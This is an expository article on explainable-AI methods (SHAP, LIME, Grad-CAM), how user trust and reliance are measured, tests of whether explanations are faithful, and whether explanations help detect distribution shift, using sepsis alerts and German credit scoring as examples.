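# Model explanations, user trust and the detection of distribution shift in healthcare and finance

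## What model explanations are and what they were meant to do

A model explanation is information given to a user or a monitoring program about why a predictive model gave a particular answer. Hospitals use predictive models to identify patients who are getting worse, and banks use them to decide who gets credit and which payments look like fraud. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow how they work internally, so the software often shows a few reasons next to the prediction. Advocates say these explanations help staff learn when to believe the model and when to overrule it. They also say explanations help people notice sooner when the model meets data that no longer resemble the data its developers built it on, a mismatch called distribution shift.

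Researchers don't agree on what an explanation is or whether clinicians need one. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue about whether medicine needs explanations and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

### Two models in use

In December 2022 two emergency departments in San Diego switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next four hours. Its inputs are vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, existing illnesses and current medication. When the risk score passes a threshold, an alert appears as the nurse opens the patient's chart, with the model's top reasons, and the nurse decides whether to call a doctor. Boussina, Shashikumar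 and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that they set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. In earlier work only about 20% of the alerts at that setting were correct. An alert is therefore probably a false alarm, and good reasons might help the nurse decide whether to act on it.

The training data are the past records that developers use to fit a model. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) built and tested COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, on data from 515,720 patients in two American health systems (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). The prediction is the risk score, and the outcome is what then happened to the patient. Boussina and colleagues count a patient as septic only if, among other things, the patient received at least four days of antibiotics, so nobody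 can mark a prediction right or wrong on the day it is made.

After the launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with a statistical projection of 11.4% for the same months without the alert. This is encouraging, although the study was a before-and-after comparison and not a randomised trial. Every nurse who got the alert also got the reasons for it, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction alone.

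The loan example comes from Germany, where the credit bureau SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to the consumer federation vzbv in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). SCHUFA's new score adds up points over twelve criteria (Biallo, 2026). Payment defaults and loans cancelled by the bank lower the score, and SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name play no part. For such a score, the training data describe past borrowers, the prediction is the score and the outcome is whether the person repays. The wait between a prediction and its outcome is called the label delay. It is much longer in lending than in an emergency department, because a default may take months or years to show.

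### Five forms of explanation

What the user gets to see varies a good deal:

- A model simple enough to read, where the calculation is its own explanation. Example: a credit score that the applicant can add up from a table of points.
- A feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. Example: "lactate +0.9, heart rate +0.4, age −0.1".
- A heat map, which colours the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction. Example: a red patch over the lower left lung on an X-ray that the model labelled as pneumonia.
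- Similar past cases. Example: "of the three earlier applicants most like this one, two repaid and one defaulted".
- A written explanation, in which a language model gives a reason in plain language. Example: "The risk is high because blood pressure has fallen since noon."

A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model computes. The other four kinds of explanation are produced afterwards by a separate calculation, which can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

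Readability has its own limits, as SCHUFA's new twelve-criteria credit score shows. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported at the launch that consumers can now recompute the score themselves, but by June vzbv was publishing complaints about how hard it was to follow. In September Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, relayed the finding of two German newsrooms that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate one for mortgages. The twelve-criteria score can therefore explain a lender's decision only if the lender used it.

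After-the-fact explanations are the most common kind in practice. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, collected 31 studies that tested explanations on clinicians and other users. Over 80% of the studies used after-the-fact methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. In finance, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms using AI, 81% had some explanation method. The most common were feature importance, which ranks inputs for the model as a whole (72%), and SHAP (64%).

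### How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM work

SHAP takes its central idea from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players. The winnings are the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose you know nothing about an applicant: your best guess at the model's output is the average. Now reveal the inputs one at a time and write down how far each one moves the expected output. The order can matter, since a missed payment may count for more once you know that the applicant's cards are full, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With M inputs, and v(S) for the output you would expect if you knew only the inputs in the set S, the SHAP value of input i is

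φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For a linear model with independent inputs almost all of this falls away. Revealing an input swaps its average for its actual value, and that moves the expected output by the same amount whatever came before. What remains is

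φ_i = β_i (x_i − mean of x_i)

where β_i is the model's weight on input i. Take an invented risk score, where higher is worse:

score = 0.04 × credit utilisation + 0.5 × missed payments

Utilisation is the percentage of the credit limit in use. The average applicant has a utilisation of 30 and 0.4 missed payments; the applicant at the desk has 80 and 2. Utilisation contributes 0.04 × (80 − 30) = 2.0 and missed payments contribute 0.5 × (2 − 0.4) = 0.8. The average score is 1.4, and 1.4 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 4.2, which is also what you get by putting 80 and 2 straight into the formula. (Lundberg and Lee's statement of the linear case starts from the model's intercept instead of the average prediction. That works only if every input averages zero. Here the intercept is 0 and the sum would come to 2.8.)

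The 2.0 is relative to a reference group. If the reference group used 60% of their limits on average, the same applicant's utilisation would contribute only 0.8, although neither the applicant nor the score would have changed. Anyone who tracks SHAP values over time therefore has to know which averages were used to calculate them. The independence assumption is also questionable, because people who use more of their credit limits probably miss more payments. Several of the standard approximations assume independence anyway.

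LIME, introduced a year before SHAP in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes thousands of altered copies of the case being explained, deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of an image, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It does badly where the model is sharply nonlinear even close to the case, because no weighted sum fits there. Lundberg and Lee later showed that the same kind of regression yields SHAP values if the copies are weighted in a particular way. LIME's own weighting is a rule of thumb, and its numbers may not add up to the prediction.

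Grad-CAM produces heat maps and, unlike LIME, needs access to the inside of the network. A convolutional image network turns a picture into a stack of coarse maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute how strongly the score for a given label would rise if each map in the last convolutional layer became more active. They weight the maps accordingly, add them up and discard negative values. This takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, whereas LIME at the time needed about ten minutes for a single image on a large network. The resulting heat map is coarse. On the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells stretched over the picture. Such a map shows a radiologist roughly where the evidence for a finding lay, but not what mattered about that spot, and it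 shows none of the evidence against the finding.

### The asthma case

The hope that explanations would protect patients owes a lot to a pneumonia project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived.)

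The team nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to try on real patients. A less accurate system in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

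The team never saw the asthma rule inside the neural network, but they inferred that it must be there because the network had learned from the same kind of data. They could have repaired that fault, but they worried about others they had no way to look for. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and the network might have learned to predict a lower risk for them as a result. So the team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could correct that by changing the weight.

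Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that is a sum of graphs, one for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. An expert can read every graph and delete or redraw the bad ones. The model was at least as accurate as the alternatives they tried (AUC 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression). It again showed asthma lowering the risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not recognised the last two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma effect.

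The graph for heart rate revealed a stranger problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because staff had entered every normal value as zero. A hospital that recorded normal heart rates would give this model values from a range where it had no training data. Someone reading the model had found a weakness that a distribution shift could later expose.

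This is good evidence that experts who read a whole model before anyone uses it can catch dangerous patterns. It is much weaker evidence for how hospitals mostly use explanations now. The experts had a readable model, time, and the job of looking for faults, whereas a nurse responding to an alert sees a short list of reasons about one patient, produced by a method that may not be faithful to the model.

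### The promise of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and argued that explanations help with both. In their example of the first, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Their method, LIME, lists sneezing and headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it, and the doctor can use their knowledge of flu to judge whether this makes sense. They also said that dataset shift, which they defined as a difference between training and test data, is particularly hard to detect and that explanations help to fix it.

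Ribeiro and colleagues' main example was a program that sorts newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones. It classified 94% of held-out posts from the same collection correctly, but only 57.3% of new web pages about religion. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header and happened to appear almost only in the atheist posts. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) and higher on the new pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the version that did worse on new pages. The researchers showed explanations from both versions to people recruited online, who knew a little about religion and were not experts in machine learning. Most picked the version that generalised better, whether the explanations came from LIME or from a cruder method.

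In a smaller test, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course judged a classifier that told wolves from huskies. The researchers had deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing ten predictions, two of them wrong, 10 students trusted the classifier. After seeing the same predictions with explanations, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

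These effects are real, but they need careful interpretation. The students answered the same questions twice and there was no control group, so some of the drop in trust may come from having a second look. In both tests, the fault was so gross that anyone could recognise it without special knowledge. In the newsgroup test, participants could also compare the model with a better one, which a nurse or a loan officer cannot do. Most importantly for the second promise, the explanations in that test were of predictions on the old posts, not on the new data. They revealed that the model would fail if the data changed. The 2016 experiments did not test whether explanations help people notice that the data have changed when a model has worked acceptably for two years.

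Still, researchers quickly adopted the language of trust. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM helps users "establish appropriate trust" and found that untrained people could use it to tell a stronger network from a weaker one. They also proposed using it to find bias in a dataset. Lundberg and Lee open their paper by stating that correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust".

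### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for explanations in hospitals and financial firms looks like this:

1. The explanation reports what the model did.
2. Users adjust their reliance correctly because of it. That is, they let the model change their decisions when it is better than they are, and not when it is worse.
3. A distribution shift changes the explanations.
4. A person or a program notices the change.
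5. This happens sooner than it would with ordinary monitoring.

Each of these premises is plausible, but none is obvious. The claim about trust requires both that explanations are faithful and that users respond to them well. Even with perfectly faithful explanations, a nurse may read an accurate list of the reasons for a wrong alert and be reassured that the alert is right. The claim about early warning requires the last three premises. If a person is monitoring the explanations, it probably requires faithfulness too, since that person has to make sense of what changed. A program may not need faithful explanations, because it only has to detect that this month's attributions differ from last year's, and even a poor attribution method might produce useful differences.

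Ordinary monitoring sets a fairly high bar for explanations as a way to detect shift. In San Diego, a dashboard compares the median of every COMPOSER input with limits from the training data. Every two weeks, the team also recalculates how many sepsis cases the model catches and how many of its alerts are right. For patients who are too unlike the training data, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. None of these checks uses an explanation. In lending, checking predictions against outcomes takes far longer because defaults are slow to appear, which leaves more time for an explanation to reveal a shift first. But a lender can check the inputs on the day they arrive. If the attributions move only because the inputs moved, a dashboard of inputs could have detected the shift just as early.

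## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

Judging whether users adjust their reliance correctly requires evidence of what they do. Much of the research on explanations instead measures how far users say they trust the model. Those answers don't establish whether their reliance is correct, because people can rely on a tool they distrust or ignore one they trust.

### An attitude and a behaviour

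The usual definition of trust comes from research on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is a behaviour. For a model that gives advice, it is how far the advice changes the user's decision. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's workload and confidence in their own skill.

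Probably only one in five of the sepsis alerts in San Diego was right. A nurse who has learned this will not put much trust in any particular alert, but may still call the doctor every time, because a needless call takes a few minutes and a missed sepsis can kill the patient. Low trust and high reliance are both sensible here. If the hospital then added reasons to the alert and a questionnaire found that the nurse's trust had gone up, nothing would have changed for the patients, since the nurse was already calling every time.

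Experiments show the same gap. In one from 1993, described by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%, the reverse of what you would expect. Attitude questionnaires are evidently a poor guide to who will catch a machine's mistakes.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

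Some studies measure the intention to act, which lies between attitude and behaviour, but not the behaviour itself. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment on how people judge financial advice from AI, measured reliance by what participants said they would do, not by what they did with any money. Stated intentions are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are, but people do not always follow through on them.

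### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They call a model trustworthy if it can do what the user trusts it to do. Suppose a loan officer trusts a credit model because its interface looks professional. That trust is unwarranted, because the officer would also trust a worse model with the same interface. The officer may well be right about this model, though, since large budgets often pay for both good models and good interfaces.

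Jacovi and colleagues describe a test for whether trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. To test an explanation this way, a hospital could degrade the model in a simulation, leave the list of reasons on the screen, and see whether the staff's trust falls. A distribution shift creates the same conditions in practice, because the model gets worse while the screen looks much the same. If staff trust the model merely because it gives reasons, they will go on trusting it after it gets worse.

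An explanation that raises trust regardless of a model's quality therefore helps when the model is good but does harm when it is bad. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their trust in a model after seeing a visual explanation, with or without a language model's written explanation of it. The written explanations raised perceived trust by an average of 0.39 standard deviations of the participants' individual changes in rating. To learn whether the extra trust was warranted, you would have to repeat the comparison with a worse model.

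An explanation can be useful without raising average trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some kinds of case than for others. If a credit model were like this, an explanation that revealed the pattern would let a loan officer trust it for the groups of applicants it handles well and distrust it for the rest. The officer's average trust might not change, and the survey question "Do you trust this model?" would not detect the benefit.

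Lee and See also describe the temporal specificity of trust, which matters for distribution shift. Temporal specificity is high if trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment, and low if it reflects only the long-term record. A nurse who trusts a system because it has worked well for two years will be slow to notice when it performs badly for a month.

### Weight of advice

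Where the user gives a number, researchers commonly measure reliance by the weight of advice. It requires the user's estimate from before they saw the model's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (model's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image as 200 days, the model estimates 220, and the sonographer's final answer is 213. The sonographer moved 13 days across a 20-day gap, so the weight given to the model's advice is 13/20 = 0.65. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if the user moved away from the model's estimate and above 1 if they moved past it.

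The formula can give extreme values when the user's first estimate is close to the model's. A sonographer who moves from 219 to 223 after seeing the model's estimate of 220 gets a weight of 4, and a few such cases can distort an average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) gave this task to ten clinicians and excluded cases where the clinician's first estimate was within a week of the model's.

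Measured reliance on advice can depend on how researchers average the weights people give it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which participants got advice from a company's AI in some rounds and from a personal AI in others. Averaging each person's weights, and then averaging across people, gives 0.38 for the company's AI and 0.41 for the personal one. Fitting a single weight for each AI to all its rounds together gives 0.65 and 0.55. The fitted weights are influenced more by rounds where the advice was far from the participant's first forecast. The choice of method therefore changes whether reliance looks moderate or heavy, and which AI participants appear to rely on more.

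An average also can't distinguish a group that moves halfway from a group in which half adopt the advice and half ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) deals with this by reporting separately how many people change their answer at all and how far those people move. (Despite the title, what the weight of advice measures is reliance. Many papers use the word "trust" for it.)

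A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a payment, has no distance to measure, so researchers count how often people switch to the model's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists this measure as the switch fraction.

### When reliance is appropriate

None of these numbers reveals whether the user was right to rely on the model. Nicolson and colleagues answer that by comparing the model's error with the error of the user's own first estimate. The user relied on the model if the final estimate is closer to the model's than the first one was. Every case then falls into one of three classes:

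- Appropriate reliance: the user relied on the model when it was better, or did not when it was worse.
- Under-reliance: the user did not rely on the model when it was better.
- Over-reliance: the user relied on the model when it was worse.

In every row, the sonographer from the earlier example revises an estimate from 200 to 213 after seeing the model's estimate of 220, which gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.65. Only the true value differs between rows.

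| True age (days) | Error of first estimate | Model's error | Error of final estimate | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | 15 | 5 | 2 | Appropriate reliance |
| 202 | 2 | 18 | 11 | Over-reliance |
| 208 | 8 | 12 | 5 | Over-reliance |

If the truth is 215, the model was more accurate and the sonographer was right to move towards it. If it is 202, the same move was over-reliance and made a nearly perfect answer worse. The definition works less well in the last row, where the truth lies between the two estimates. Moving towards the model counts as over-reliance because the model was less accurate than the sonographer, yet the final answer is closer to the truth than either estimate. Nicolson and colleagues state that they classify the behaviour, not the improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) handles such cases better. Its benchmark is the performance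 of someone who combines the two estimates in the best possible way. Nicolson and colleagues' classification is also coarse because it treats a move from 200 to 201 the same as a move to 220, which is a good reason to report the weight of advice as well.

A further objection is that the sonographer doesn't know the truth when answering. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the model's average error was less than half the clinicians' unaided error, so moving towards the model was sensible even in the cases where it turned out badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a decision is flawed only if it falls short of the best response to the information the person had. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast is bad has not made a mistake if it stays dry. To apply this standard, an experiment must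 give participants enough information to work out the best response, including how their answers will be scored. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about people's flawed decisions with AI, only 10 gave participants enough information.

I take this to limit what a count of over-reliance means, not to make it useless.

The count measures how often the model misled people. It reflects badly on the users only if they had a way to tell good advice from bad, which explanations are supposed to provide.

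For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest scheme counts every acceptance of a wrong answer as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this approach in 10 of them. Its weakness is that a doctor who would have missed the sepsis anyway counts as over-relying on a model that also missed it. Another 10 experiments used a pair of ratios that avoid the problem by looking only at cases where the user's first answer and the model's disagree. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, give the definitions:

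relative AI reliance = switches to the model's correct answer / cases where the user was first wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the user was first right and the model wrong

A user who can tell good advice from bad scores high on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, while one who always defers to the model scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

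### What an experiment has to include

Both the weight of advice and these ratios require an unaided first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected. This step makes the experiments less realistic, because a nurse who gets an alert has not first written down a judgement. Having to write one down may also make people think harder than they would on a busy ward.

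To measure what an explanation adds beyond the prediction, an experiment also needs a group that sees the prediction alone. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that people who got predictions with explanations did better than people who got no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who got predictions alone by only 0.09. In the studies with a low risk of bias, this second difference was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An experiment that compares explained AI with no AI will therefore mostly measure the benefit of the prediction, which may be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Haag excluded 82 reports because they lacked a suitable control group.

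Nicolson and colleagues had the same clinicians work without the model, then with its predictions, and then with predictions and explanations, in stages at least a day apart. This design makes good use of ten people who differ a lot from one another. But the explanations always came last, so practice could have produced some of the change between the final two stages. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that practice contributed to some clinicians' growing confidence. Haag excluded designs that gave the same people several kinds of support, for a similar reason. Randomly assigning some clinicians to see the predictions alone a second time would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

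The experiment must also include cases where the model is wrong, because a test with only correct predictions would show the benefit of a persuasive explanation and miss the harm. Suppose the model corrects a clinician's mistake in 20 cases and contradicts a correct answer in 10. With predictions alone, clinicians switch in 12 of the 20 and keep their answer in 7 of the 10, so they get 19 of the 30 disagreements right. With an explanation that only makes the model more persuasive, they switch in 16 of the 20 and keep their answer in 5 of the 10, so they get 21 right. Accuracy rises even though clinicians reject fewer of the model's errors. If a distribution shift then reverses the proportions, so that the model is wrong in 20 of the disagreements and right in 10, clinicians who switch at the same rates would get 20 right without the explanation and 18 with it.

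It is hard to collect enough cases that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a clinician is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the clinician will be right and the model wrong on about five of 65 images. Researchers can add more errors, but participants are then working with a less accurate model than a hospital would buy, and they may notice.

The choice of participants also matters. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust also requires risk. If participants already know the answer, or lose nothing by getting it wrong, their stated trust in the model is weak evidence of whether a loan officer who must account for a default would trust it.

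### The correlation between explainability and trust

The broadest evidence on explanations and trust is a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis (2025). By their count of methods, it covers 90 studies, of which 60 measured trust by survey and 30 by qualitative means such as interviews. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Atf and Lewis call this moderate in the abstract and weak in the body of the paper. "Weak" is more accurate, since at that correlation differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

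The narrow interval describes only the average correlation. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance (the I² statistic). The estimated variance of the true correlations is 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If they follow a bell curve, most lie between 0 and 0.4. Explainability and trust are therefore noticeably correlated in some settings but hardly correlated in others.

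The pooled correlation between explainability and trust is decent evidence that people tend to report somewhat more trust in more explainable systems, but it doesn't by itself show that explanations cause the trust. A well-funded system may have both clear explanations and accurate predictions, and a user who likes a system may rate it highly on everything. Studies that randomly assign the explanations avoid this problem, but a pooled correlation still doesn't show whether the trust was warranted, because added trust in a failing model raises the correlation as much as added trust in a good one.

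Reported trust also only partly predicts reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which scores on trust scales had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If explainability affected behaviour only through reported trust, and if this correlation and the 0.196 correlation between explainability and reported trust held in the same setting, the correlation between explainability and following the advice would be roughly 0.196 × 0.425 = 0.08. That includes following wrong advice.

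## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, which nobody can tell just by looking at it. Looking lets a doctor judge only plausibility, or how well the explanation fits what the doctor would expect. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, warn radiologists that an explanation can have either quality without the other.

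Some models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Suppose such a model labels an X-ray correctly because of the drain, but the heat map highlights the area where the lung has collapsed. The doctor finds the map convincing because they would have pointed to the same area. But the map doesn't show what the model relied on, and the model may well miss a collapsed lung in the next patient, who has no drain yet. A map that highlighted the drain would look absurd, but it would be far more useful because it would reveal this weakness.

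A map can look plausible without coming from a model. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) averaged all the boxes that marked pneumonia in their training and validation X-rays into a single map, which they used for every patient. This map matched the marked disease in new X-rays better than seven of the eight heat map methods they tested, presumably because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest.

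### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good map. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that describes the network should change when someone destroys them. The test has four steps:

1. Make a heat map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
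3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with a similarity score.

If the last map still resembles the first, the method would have drawn much the same map for an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a second network on the same images with their labels shuffled. It memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for both networks can't explain how images relate to their labels.

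Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. It works like the plain gradient but discards negative values as it traces the score back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. The maps from both failed methods looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, so a viewer who expects the map to show a bird will see one.

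Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in the map because the multiplication copies the picture's shapes into it. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original map almost at once. A program that compared the signed values would have detected this change, which a person could easily miss.

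### What later tests found

Some of the 2018 results did not hold when Arun and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the test on two sets of chest X-rays. A method passed if its map from the fully randomised network resembled the original map less than the maps of two different patients resembled each other. Guided Backpropagation now passed on both sets, as did Grad-CAM. The plain gradient passed on pneumonia but failed on collapsed lungs. XRAI, which builds its map out of whole regions, was the best of the eight methods at locating disease but failed the test on both sets.

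The result of a sanity check for saliency maps depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the check in which each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed it.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two deeper problems with the test. First, a useless method that produces random specks can get an excellent score, because two maps of random specks don't resemble each other. Second, a faithful map may rightly stay similar when the upper layers' weights are randomized. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random, so it should stay blank in both maps. When Binder and colleagues instead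 blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's score fell, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient.

Failing the randomisation test is a reason to suspect an explanation method, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness. The test can still expose serious faults in newer methods. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026), the maps from LeGrad barely changed when only the last block of the network was randomised, with correlations above 0.93, even though the predicted disease class changed in between a third and two thirds of the images.

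Hiding parts of the image seems a more direct test, since it measures whether the highlighted regions matter to the prediction, but the tester has to replace the hidden parts with something. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tried several replacements on a breast MRI model. They hid patches in order of supposed importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster, which suggests a more faithful map.

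| Order in which patches were hidden | Patches painted black | Patches removed from the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the heat maps did hardly better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues think the patches made the scans so unlike the training data that the model failed wherever they were placed. When they removed the patches from the computation instead, clear differences appeared. Yet in their example of a malignant tumour, all the methods in the table highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist judging by eye could have accepted any of them. The study covers only one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly.

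### Why two methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that 84% of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The methods may measure different things, so a disagreement doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong.

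Explanation methods can disagree because they use different baselines. For a linear model with independent inputs, Integrated Gradients uses the same formula as SHAP, except that it typically measures each input from zero instead of from the average. The invented risk score from earlier is 0.04 × credit utilisation + 0.5 × missed payments, and the average applicant has a utilisation of 30 and 0.4 missed payments. A new applicant with a utilisation of 40 and 2 missed payments has a score of 2.6.

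| Baseline | Utilisation | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.6 | 1.0 | Utilisation |
| Average applicant | 0.4 | 0.8 | Missed payments |

Both rows are exact. The top row explains the score of 2.6 relative to a baseline of 0, and the bottom row explains it relative to the average of 1.4. A loan officer who wants to know what is unusual about this applicant needs the bottom row, but an on-screen explanation may not show its baseline.

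In images, the choice of baseline can hide evidence. If the baseline is black, a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero, whatever the model does with it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a collapsed lung leaves a pocket of air in the chest, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline will tend to understate the importance of that pocket. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) describes GradientSHAP as drawing its baselines at random instead of fixing one.

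Correlated inputs are another source. Suppose that a simpler model ignores missed payments and computes 0.04 × utilisation. The average score is 1.2, and an applicant with a utilisation of 80 and 2 missed payments scores 3.2, so there is a gap of 2.0 to explain. SHAP needs to know what output to expect if you knew only the missed payments, and there are two ways to work that out:

- Treat the inputs as independent. Missed payments then tell you nothing about the output. Utilisation gets the full 2.0 and missed payments get 0.
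- Look at real applicants with 2 missed payments. If their average utilisation is 60, the expected output rises from 1.2 to 2.4. Averaged over both orders of revealing the inputs, missed payments get 0.6 and utilisation gets 1.4.

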